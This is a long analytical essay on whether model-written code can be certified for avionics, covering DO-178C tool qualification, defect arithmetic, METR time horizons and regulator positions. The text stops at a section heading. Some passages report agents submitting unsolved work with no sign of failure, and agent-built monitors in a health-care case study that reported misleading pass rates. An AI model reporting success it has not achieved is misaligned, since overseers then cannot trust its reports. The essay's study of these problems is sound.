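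Most DO-178C objectives concern work products, so a team can still check that model-written code is accurate, traceable and tested. It is harder to justify expecting that few faults will remain after those checks. Decades of similar projects support that expectation for code by experienced engineers, but for model-written code the team needs stronger checks, such as a proof that the code meets a contract written by somebody other than the model, or measurements of the model's past errors.

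### From benchmark scores to defects

Benchmarks measure the share of tasks a model passes, not how often its software would fail in service. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.2% on small firmware programs, so about one program in 55 failed a hidden check. The score does not measure how often the other 54 would fail over a year of continuous use.

In the agents' repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment, the worst program that passed the 200 entry tests later failed on about 1% of a million inputs. By the rule above, passing those 200 tests could exclude only failure rates higher than about 1.5% per input. At the airspeed code's 50 cycles a second, a 1% failure rate would produce a wrong answer roughly every two seconds. Even a program that passed all million tests could have a failure rate of three per million, which would mean a failure about every two hours if every cycle brought a fresh random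 input.

A measured error rate is more useful for estimating how many defects a project will contain. The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose a model writes 500 functions for an airspeed unit, and each has a 2% chance of containing a defect:

500 × 0.02 = 10 expected defects.

Two checks, such as a review and a set of tests, then catch 80% of defects each. If their misses are unrelated, the expected number left is

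10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Now suppose that half the defects are invisible to both checks, because the code, the review and the tests share a misreading. These common-cause errors all survive:

5 + (5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 5.2.

The same model and the same pair of checks therefore leave 13 times as many defects. Adding a third check of the same kind would reduce the number only from 5.2 to 5.04. A model with half the error rate would halve the number to 2.6 if the hidden share stayed the same. A new source of evidence that exposed half the hidden defects, such as icing trials or airline pilots in a simulator, would help about as much.

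The number of defects still doesn't determine how often the software fails. In Butler and Finelli's example program, the second correction reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to 11%, while the fourth reduced it only from 0.26% to 0.21%. The 5.2 remaining defects might likewise include one that affects every flight and one that never matters.

### How reliably agents repeat a success

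The illustration gives each function a fixed chance of a defect, but an agent that succeeds once may fail when given the same task again. It may also submit failed work with no sign that anything is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of reliability on longer tasks. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, has an agent try each one six times, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% time horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14 and a half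 hours but an 80% horizon of about one hour.

A predicted success rate of 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again can help with the mixed third if somebody can recognise the good result, but it wastes money on the tasks that the agent always fails.

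The exact lengths are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced the 50% figures for recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

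METR's latest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week-long figure presumably refers to a 50% success rate. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

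Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried, but the lengths themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

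METR's suites have mostly contained well-specified tasks that a program can grade. Performance is much lower on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. For comparable models, Naam's estimates from METR's chart were about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). He derived those estimates from another index rather than from METR's own tests, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be smaller.

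Other evidence supports this conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In its new release, METR also had models design evaluations for its staff. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful, although METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Much avionics work is more like these tasks than like a graded programming exercise, because no program can check whether a list of possible sensor faults is complete.

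Even 80% is a low standard for avionics. If a component requires ten tasks and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete all ten without help only about 11% of the time. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the same rule as for failure-free hours, an agent would have to complete about 300 varied tasks without a mistake to show a failure rate below 1%.

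### How people compare

This arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the code. No human team has demonstrated a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing, either. A fair comparison between models and human experts needs error rates for both, but METR's human times leave out the attempts in which the experts failed.

The closest comparison is a missile-launch program that both students and agents wrote from the same specification. Butler and Finelli report that the students' programs averaged about 700 failures per million inputs. The agents' accepted programs averaged 387, and a single bad program accounted for more than half of that. On this evidence the agents did better, but the students were not professional avionics engineers, and the models' training data may have included the problem.

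Professional teams have done much better than typical programmers. Charles Fishman's 1996 article *They Write the Right Stuff* describes the group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software. Its last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error apiece, while comparable commercial software would have had an estimated 5,000. Hall and Chapman's *Correctness by Construction* (2002) reports four faults after delivery in about 100,000 lines of security software for smart cards, written by a team that used formal methods. The table adds the invented airspeed unit, assuming 30 lines per function:

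| Software | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Space Shuttle flight software | 0.002 |
| Smart-card security software | 0.04 |
| Comparable commercial software, as estimated for the Shuttle comparison | 12 |
| Illustration: model-written, unrelated misses | 0.03 |
| Illustration: model-written, half the defects hidden | 0.35 |

The published figures count only errors that somebody found, and people look harder for errors in a spacecraft than in an office program. Even so, the human figures differ by a factor of 5,000, far more than any plausible difference between an average programmer and a current model. The Shuttle group got its results through slow, repeated checking, and a model used in the same process might also leave very few defects. A non-expert with a model would be trying to match the top row without the people who did that checking.

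### Accidents and recalls

As of December 2026, no accident or recall appears to have been publicly traced to model-written code in a certified product. This is weak evidence that such code is safe. Companies rarely disclose which parts of a product a model wrote, and an investigator who finds a faulty comparison in the code may have no reason to ask whether a model wrote it. Certified aircraft systems also take so long to develop that few could contain much model-written code yet.

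Nobody can estimate a failure rate from the absence of accidents without knowing how many hours model-written code has run. Suppose 1,000 aircraft carried an airspeed unit with model-written software, and each flew 3,000 hours a year. A year without a failure would show a rate below about one failure per million hours. To show a rate below one per billion hours, the fleet would have to fly for a thousand years without a failure or a change to the software.

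## Getting the software and the tool accepted by a certification authority

Without a measured failure rate, the authority has to judge the airspeed software by how the company developed and checked it. If a model did part of that work, the authority may also want evidence about the model, depending on which checks the company has stopped doing.

### When a tool needs qualification

Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires tool qualification when a company uses a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and doesn't verify the tool's output as DO-178C prescribes. A program that writes C code therefore needs no qualification if engineers review and test every line as they would a colleague's code. If a company relies on a program to check code against the MISRA rules and nobody repeats the check, it must qualify that program.

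A companion document, DO-330, describes what qualification involves. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends partly on the harm a faulty tool could do, for which LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* gives three criteria:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so a faulty tool could insert an error.
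- Criterion 2 covers checking tools that could miss an error, if the company also uses their results to justify dropping other checks or development work.
- Criterion 3 covers checking tools that could miss an error, if the company relies on them only for the check they automate.

DO-178C combines the criterion with the software level:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
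|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Code generators are held to the strictest qualification levels because they can introduce errors directly into the aircraft's software. A checking tool's mistake does harm only if the tool misses an error that is already in the code.

The same checker can fall under different criteria in different projects. Suppose a proof tool shows that the counter behind the airspeed flag can't overflow. If the team uses this result only to replace a manual search for overflows, the tool needs TQL-5. If the team also uses it to justify dropping the tests that run the counter for a long time, the tool needs TQL-4 at Level A.

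LDRA's page suggests that a code generator moves from criterion 1 to criterion 2 after qualification. That doesn't fit the definitions on the same page, because the generator's output still becomes part of the airborne software. Qualification makes an error less likely but doesn't change which criterion applies.

### One model under five plans

The rule applies to how a company uses a tool, so the same model can need no qualification in one project and the highest level in another. For Level A airspeed software, the possibilities include these:

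| What the model does | What people and other tools do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | Review and test all of it as DO-178C requires | None |
| Writes the code | Test it but skip the code review | TQL-1 |
| Reviews the code | An engineer reviews all of it too | None |
| Reviews the code | Nobody else reviews it | TQL-5 |
| Reviews the code | Nobody else reviews it, and the team drops some tests because of the review | TQL-4 |

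A company can use any model, even an unreliable one, if engineers verify everything the model writes. EASA (2026) took this position in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA wrote that AI-based tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that a company should qualify a tool if it relies on the tool's output without such verification. Because EASA wrote "may", particular areas of aviation could still have stricter rules.

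To fully verify an agent's changes, somebody has to complete every check that DO-178C requires at the software's level. The developers who approve the changes because the code looks right and the tests pass have not done this, and neither has a non-expert who watches the airspeed display and sees sensible numbers.

This limits what a company can save. At the seven-to-one ratio of verification to other development costs that Moy and Ledinot reported for some projects, everything except verification makes up

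1 ÷ (1 + 7) = 12.5%

of the cost. A model that produced perfect requirements, design and code for nothing would save no more than that if the cost of verification stayed the same. Seven to one is an extreme ratio, and a project that spent equal amounts on the two could save up to half.

A team can save some verification effort without qualifying the model. The model can draft tests for an engineer to check, or find errors before the formal review so that the team repeats fewer reviews. But if the team omits a required check because the model has done it, the team has to qualify the model, regardless of how much code the model writes.

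The table also shows that a model may replace the human reviewer at the least demanding qualification level, even in Level A software. That is reasonable if the reviewer's mistakes are largely independent of the author's. If one model both wrote and reviewed the airspeed code, the same misreading could cause an error and keep the review from catching it. A company that proposed this would meet the criteria as written, but the authority would have a good reason to object.

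### Why a model is hard to qualify

To qualify a tool, the company first writes tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do in that project. According to LDRA, these must be consistent, verifiable, and detailed enough to show that the tool does the work it replaces. For a coverage tool, one requirement might be to report every decision that the tests never made false. An engineer can test this by writing small programs with known gaps in their tests and checking whether the tool finds the gaps.

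The equivalent for a code-writing model would be "write correct C for any requirement in English". Nobody can verify that by comparing the model's output with a list of right answers, because the right answer depends on what each requirement means and sometimes on what it leaves out. The original airspeed requirement didn't cover missing readings, so no such list could have included the correct code for handling them.

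QGen, a conventional code generator from AdaCore, avoids this problem by doing a much narrower job. Engineers draw the software as a diagram in Simulink, a widely used design program, and QGen turns the diagram into C or Ada. AdaCore has offered it with qualification evidence for TQL-1. Each block QGen supports, such as one that takes the larger of two numbers, has a fixed meaning and translation, so AdaCore can specify the block's output, test it, and trace it to the part of QGen that produces it. A company that uses the qualified version can skip checks that the code matches the diagram.

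QGen's qualification covers only the translation of the diagram into code, so an expert still has to design the diagram. If the diagram compares the difference with 10 knots but doesn't handle "not a number", the code QGen generates will have the same fault. To replace the expert, a language model would have to take over the design work.

At TQL-1, the toolmaker has to develop the tool with about the same care as Level A software, including traceability from its requirements to its code and tests that achieve MC/DC. A language model can't usefully meet these requirements because its behaviour comes from its weights. The code that runs it mostly multiplies and adds large lists of numbers and makes few decisions, so a handful of prompts might cover nearly every line without revealing anything about how the model handles a sensor fault. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*,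 signed in July 2024, points out that even an aircraft neural network with thousands of weights contains arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement. Current language models have far more weights.

TQL-5 looks easier to reach, because it requires no evidence of how the toolmaker developed the tool. The company only has to show that the tool meets its operational requirements in the company's own environment. Suppose a model only reports comparisons that mishandle "not a number" values. Engineers plant 300 of them in sample code, and the model finds them all. By the rule for failure-free tests, the engineers can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of such comparisons.

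That result holds only for comparisons like the planted ones. A conventional checker lists every floating-point comparison by parsing the code, so it doesn't miss one because the surrounding code is unfamiliar. A model may find a fault in one file and miss the same fault in another because the variable names differ. If the supplier updates the model, the team has to repeat its 300 tests.

Language models are also harder to qualify because their output can vary. Programs that run them usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same request can produce different code each time. The older guidance, DO-178B, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) asked whether an AI tool could ever earn certification credit without a person's involvement, since its results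 are approximations. Charrier works for Wind River, which makes operating systems for avionics.

A company can prevent much of the variation in a model's answers by running one fixed version on its own computers and turning off random sampling. The lack of a specification is harder to solve, because a model that answers consistently may still be wrong.

Charrier suggests, among other uses, that AI tools could read existing code and write the requirements for it. This could fill gaps in the documents, but it could also turn mistakes into requirements. Given the faulty airspeed code, a model might write that the counter shall return to zero when a reading is "not a number". The code would then match its requirement and pass a test based on it, and only someone who checked the requirement against what the aircraft needs would find the mistake.

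Each project also has to qualify the tool for itself. LDRA explains that vendors sell kits with test cases, expected results and template documents, but the company developing the avionics has to run the tests in its own setup and take responsibility for the results. A certificate from an inspection body such as TÜV helps in several other industries but doesn't count toward qualification under DO-330. A model's supplier therefore couldn't qualify it once for all customers.

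A more practical approach is to leave the model unqualified and qualify a conventional tool that checks its output. Proof suits this approach well because the tool that accepts or rejects each proof follows fixed rules, even if the model may need forty attempts to find a valid one. That makes the tool a far better candidate for qualification than the model. Engineers would still have to review the contract and test the compiled program, but nobody would have to rely on the model's description of its proof.

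### What happens to a compiler's output

Supporters of model-written code argue that programmers could accept a model's translation of English into code without reading it, as they already do with a compiler's translation of C.

In avionics, engineers usually leave the compiler unqualified too, but they check its output. Testers run the compiled program, so a compiler error that affects a tested behaviour makes a test fail. Under DO-178C, once the company has successfully verified a product, the compiler is acceptable for that product only.

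At Level A, engineers also have to verify any machine code that they can't trace to the source code. The usual example is a check that a program isn't reading beyond the end of a list. When an Ada programmer writes a short expression to read airspeed number *i* from the list of three, the compiler may add a test that *i* is between 1 and 3, with a branch to an error routine if it isn't. Tests can achieve full MC/DC on the source code without taking that branch. If the error routine stops the program, the aircraft loses its airspeed output, so engineers have to show that the added code is correct.

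The comparison with compilers therefore supports using an unqualified model only if engineers verify its output, which DO-178C already allows. Engineers also have good reasons to check a model's translation more thoroughly than a compiler's.

The C standard defines what most statements in C mean, and coding standards such as MISRA help programmers avoid the exceptions. When a compiler translates a statement incorrectly, an engineer can point to the rule it broke. English has no such standard, so two competent engineers may disagree about whether "flag any source that differs from the middle value" applies to a missing reading, with no rule to settle the question.

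Requirements-based tests also protect better against compiler errors than against errors by a model that writes code from English requirements. A compiler works from source code, so its errors can't come from a misreading of the requirements that the tester shares. A model can misread a requirement in the same way as the tester, particularly if the tester is also a model.

Compilers and models also differ in how they handle changes. If the threshold moves from 10 knots to 12, the programmer edits one number, and the compiler produces nearly the same program as before. If a team treated the English text as its source and had a model regenerate the code, the model might restructure unrelated functions, and the team would have to review them all again. The team can avoid this by keeping the accepted C code under configuration control and having the model make small edits to it, but it would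 then be using the model as a programmer rather than as a compiler.

Models may come to make fewer translation errors than compilers. A company that believed its model had done so would still need to demonstrate it to an authority, and tool qualification is the existing procedure for that.

### Rules for AI on board and rules for AI that writes code

Most of the new aviation rules about AI concern systems that run in the aircraft or are used in its operation, such as a neural network that recognises a runway in a camera image during the approach. Nobody wrote the steps the network follows, and its behaviour depends on its training data. If a language model writes the airspeed code, however, the aircraft runs ordinary C that an engineer can read, trace and test, and the model itself is not installed on the aircraft.

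The distinction matters because a missing rule for onboard AI doesn't prohibit model-written code, and a new rule for onboard AI wouldn't approve it.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA discusses both uses. For AI in the aircraft, it gives priority to systems whose training ends before they enter service over systems that continue to learn in flight. It estimates that authorities might agree on methods for the most critical of these systems in three to five years.

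Under the roadmap, companies that use AI to help develop software are still responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA considers its existing guidance general enough to cover such work, though it wasn't written with AI in mind. The agency also wants people to treat AI as an algorithm rather than a colleague, because calling it a copilot or an engineer blurs who is responsible. An applicant couldn't answer a question about the airspeed flag by saying that the model had decided it.

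The roadmap suggests that models could automate software development, testing and requirements tracing with more assurance than people achieve by hand, but warns that they can invent material. It makes research on this a high priority. In the longer term, the FAA hopes that a model could read all of an aircraft's compliance documents and find gaps between them. Such a model might have helped Boeing find the documents it left out of date when it raised the MCAS limit.

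The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024. One would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents, and to discuss it with the agency early. The other would list points for companies to consider when using machine learning to develop airborne equipment. Position papers on particular uses were due in early 2026. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policy of any kind on 28 September 2026.

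The FAA has also barred its own staff from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, AIN (2025) reported. An FAA engineer could not have justified approving the airspeed code by citing a model's opinion of it. The rule came from an interim notice, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), which had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026. In November 2026, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was exploring AI for certifying novel aviation technology (Daleo, *Bedford*, 2026). He was describing possible uses, and his remark didn't change what applicants have to show.

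In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for a later extension. A planned second proposal would apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

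In June 2026 EASA also released a draft extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. The draft also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation ran until 12 August.

None of this determines how a company should treat a model that writes C. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows work on AI-based tools as separate from the rules on trustworthy AI. EASA's clearest published statement on the subject so far is in its September conference paper, and it closely follows the principle in DO-178C. Companies are also building tools for certification work itself. Ryan lists Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification and compliance requirements, among ten finalists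 in a competition that EASA held that month.

EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering society, have been writing a joint standard for aviation products that contain AI (EUROCAE's ED-324 and SAE's ARP6983). *AI-based Tooling*, a June 2026 presentation from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. The standard covers AI in the product, so it would be of little use to a company whose aircraft carries only conventional code.

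ISO 22440, which was still a draft in June, is more relevant. It covers functional safety and AI systems in general, and has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If that appendix stays in the final version, it could give engineers a shared way to describe the risks of a coding agent. The standard wouldn't replace DO-330 in an aircraft project unless the authority agreed to accept it, and TÜV certificates show that an authority may give little credit for approval under another industry's rules.

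*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, in NASA's software handbook, recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. It also warns that there is still no provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles. But it later allows AI as safety-critical code if the project has a vetted plan for developing, training and testing it and can explain why it needs AI there.

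Nearly all of the NASA handbook's guidance on AI concerns AI inside a system, and covers training data, changing conditions and monitoring in service. The handbook also encourages projects to use AI tools to find defects and gaps in test coverage, provided that assurance staff validate the tools' use and results. It links the use of AI to NASA's existing requirement on automatically generated source code. The handbook applies to NASA projects, so airliner manufacturers can learn from it but don't have to follow it.

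### Models that write safety arguments

Certification also requires people to explain why the evidence is sufficient. They do this with an assurance argument, which links claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. One claim about the airspeed firmware might be that a single faulty probe can't put a wrong speed on the display, with tests of the voting code as evidence. Engineers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. For example, if two probes share a heater supply, one electrical fault could let both ice up.

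The FAA's roadmap mentions that companies can already generate certification documents automatically. Partly because of this remark, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that models are fit for such work. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they found 14 works on the subject, mostly preprints and workshop or conference papers. Seven proposed using models to write arguments or parts of them, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal notation, with some proposing more than one of these uses.

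Only eight of the 14 works reported a study of how well the idea worked. Four works tested models' knowledge with questions such as how many kinds of element a notation for arguments has. The answers are in online manuals, and someone who can recite them may still be unable to judge whether a set of tests supports a claim.

Six studies tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of those that people had written. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples in these studies were published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what an aircraft project has to consider.

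Scoring models against a human list also means that if the people who compiled the list overlooked the shared heater supply, a model would get no credit for finding it and no penalty for missing it. The studies that compared models and prompts used similar measures, so they could show which model came closest to the list but not whether any was good enough.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that a model can write a full safety argument in any field. They list 14 open questions, including whether readers of a model's argument would notice evidence against it, whether anyone would seek more evidence when it was needed, and how the total cost of certification would change. They are most concerned about the people involved. Supervising a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and little is known about how well engineers do it. An engineer who approves a fluent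 draft may never think about the heater supply, which they would have had to consider if they had written the argument themselves.

They also doubt that models would save much money. The hoped-for benefit was better arguments in twelve of the works and lower costs in six, but most of the expense lies in gathering data and thinking, so reducing typing would save little. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with a written collection of common patterns of argument and doubt, or with a checklist of defeaters, a comparison missing from the studies. If models work by absorbing those patterns, engineers might do just as well with the collection or the checklist.

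Their prediction that language models will struggle with unusual cases is weaker than the rest of their case. They base it on how models work, describing them as producers of "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning text produced without regard for the truth. Later results, such as the machine-checked proofs and the flaws that models found in drone autopilots, count partly against the prediction. Their criticism of the studies doesn't depend on it, and a study that used the wrong measure remains flawed even if models improve.

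The autopilot research suggests a better way to test defeaters. The flaws were new, so the models couldn't have copied them from a published list, and experts judged each report on its merits. But simulators, which could reproduce a suspected flaw in the autopilot, can't establish that a safety argument has considered everything it should. A convincing study would give engineers an unfamiliar system with known weaknesses, and compare the time spent and weaknesses missed by those who had a model and those who had only a checklist.

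### What a company tells the authority

Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. According to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, an Airbus specialist named documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications. This statement of the company's plans doesn't show that either use works or that a model has written any certified code. A model that drafts documents needs no qualification if engineers check every document, but an assistant that advises pilots in flight would come under the rules for onboard AI.

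For the airspeed unit, a company would declare its use of a model in the software plan it submits at the start. It might explain there that a model drafts the C code, that engineers review and test all of that code, and that the company claims no certification credit for the model's work. The company would also need to record which code, tests and documents the model drafted. Otherwise neither its reviewers nor the authority could confirm that someone had checked the model's work.

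The plan works only if the team follows it. If the project falls behind and the team stops having people review files the model has marked as routine, it has replaced a required check with the model's judgement, even if the code is no worse. At Level A, the team would then have to review those files or qualify the model that wrote them to TQL-1.

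## Choosing who directs the model

The company's plan requires engineers to check everything a model writes, so they must be able to find its mistakes. Experienced engineers cost more than beginners, which gives a company reason to ask whether a model can help a non-expert match an expert's results. Non-experts using a model often come close on short tasks with a visible outcome, but the evidence is much less favourable for complete systems and for faults that nobody can see by trying the product.

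### A jet engine in four weeks

MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes the JARVIS Challenge, in which 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with AI as their main engineering partner. Each engine was meant to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust on Jet-A, ordinary airliner fuel, and complete five 60-second runs. Students had machine shops, professional design software and almost unlimited use of the leading models. Some teams were all first-years, while others were mostly final-year students, and many members had never seen the inside of a gas turbine.

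One team withdrew in the first week. The others used models to summarise textbooks, learn the design software, compare designs and look for suppliers, and one team set up an agent as its project manager. Problems began in the second week, when the teams had to produce detailed drawings and order parts. The models invented facts, agreed too readily with the students and reasoned poorly about physical objects. The models also found suppliers who didn't want to work to such a tight schedule. The suppliers who delivered were mostly people the students already knew.

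Three teams became finalists. Fast and Fractured, whose members had no gas turbine experience, relied heavily on AI to compare possible layouts. It was the only finalist whose small test combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns, lit on the first attempt. Its complete engine also ran, but the rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized. The winner, 811 Crew, included members who had taken gas turbine design courses, and the team resisted using AI throughout. Its engine started, switched to Jet-A and produced net thrust. MIT gives no thrust figure and doesn't say whether the engine completed its five runs.

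The contest had no control group, so it does not show that knowledge mattered more than AI. Every team had the models and decided for itself how much to use them, so the winners differed from the runners-up in both experience and AI use. If all seven teams had been equally good and AI had made no difference, the most sceptical team would still have had a one-in-seven chance of winning. MIT also does not say whether the rotor seized because of the design, a badly made part or the assembly. One of the organisers, Zachary Cordero, reports that results correlated strongly with year of study, but older students may also have known more about machining and had more contacts among suppliers.

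Fast and Fractured is also an imperfect example of a non-expert team. MIT counts it as one of the two more senior teams, so its members were new to turbines but not to engineering. All the teams also had some expert help from professors, who reviewed their progress every week and gave hints, such as asking whether a team knew what a rabbet fit was (a joint in which a step in one part holds another in position).

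Engineering students new to turbines got a combustor working within weeks, and one success is enough to show that this is possible. But their engine's rotor seized, so a working combustor did not guarantee a working engine. A non-expert whose airspeed code passes its tests on a desktop computer is roughly where the students were when their combustor worked. The code still has to meet its deadlines on the real processor, with real sensors attached.

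### A health-care platform without a programmer

The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* had no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents wrote her system, and she controlled what they were allowed to change. A working health-care practice depended on the system for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking.

She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach before the agent wrote any code. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by another agent that hadn't seen the original conversation. She then tried it herself in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. For difficult decisions, she put the same question separately to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. She also had the tests checked with planted faults,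 because she didn't trust a test just because it passed.

The researchers compared her accumulated checks with four public security references that nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for somebody who couldn't have written the platform, but it shows only that a check existed for each of the 69, and an attacker needs just one weakness. The references may also have been in the models' training data.

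Some of the checks turned out to be misleading. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. With 20 checks, of which 18 pass and two never run, a report like that shows

18 ÷ 18 = 100%

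instead of 90%. In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

Professional programmers make mistakes like these too, and the study has no professional team for comparison. It covers one operator, who helped design the process she described, although the researchers checked her account against project records. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to missing the same kinds of errors.

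Inspection worked well for web pages because the operator could book an appointment on one and see whether it appeared in the calendar. But a usable backup looks the same as an unusable one until somebody needs it. The airspeed flag has the same problem because it matters only after a source has failed, so normal flying never tests it. A monitor might confirm that source 1 sends a reading in every cycle without detecting that a stuck converter is repeating an old number.

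Timing faults are even harder to see. Suppose the airspeed code misses its deadline once in a million cycles. At 50 cycles a second, that happens about once in

1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 seconds,

or five and a half hours, and the display may be wrong for only a fiftieth of a second. Somebody watching the display would almost certainly miss it. A hardware-in-the-loop rig could serve as a staging copy of the aircraft, but only for somebody who knows which faults to simulate.

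### Knowing the subject and knowing how to program

People who know more get better results from a model, even when the result is visible. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web applications by writing prompts and trying the results, without seeing the code. The quality of the applications correlated with scores on a computer science test (0.39) and with writing skill (0.29). The squares of these correlations, about 15% and 8%, are the shares of the variation in quality that each could account for alone.

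Computer science achievement still predicted success after Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning ability. The students couldn't read the code, so their knowledge presumably helped them describe what they wanted or notice when something was wrong. The correlations were modest, but the tasks suited beginners, since most people can tell whether a button works.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that subject knowledge matters more than being a programmer. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of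 the time and experts 15%. Occupation made less difference: in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

These findings come from a vendor's observations of its own customers, not from an experiment. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert. Success counted as verified if there was evidence such as passing tests or saved changes. The faulty airspeed code could easily have met that standard, because it passes every test that uses ordinary readings.

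An engineer who understands airspeed probes but rarely programs might direct a model better than an experienced web developer would, because the engineer is more likely to ask about the probes icing over. Somebody else would still have to review the C code.

Knowing the subject may also help more at some stages of the work than at others. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. They were as good as the specialists at brainstorming, but those furthest from their own field did 13% worse at carrying out the work. The experience described in Fast and Fractured fits that pattern, though one engine isn't enough to confirm it.

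### What people understand of code they didn't write

A non-expert who directs a model for long enough might be expected to become an expert. Two experiments suggest that this won't happen automatically.

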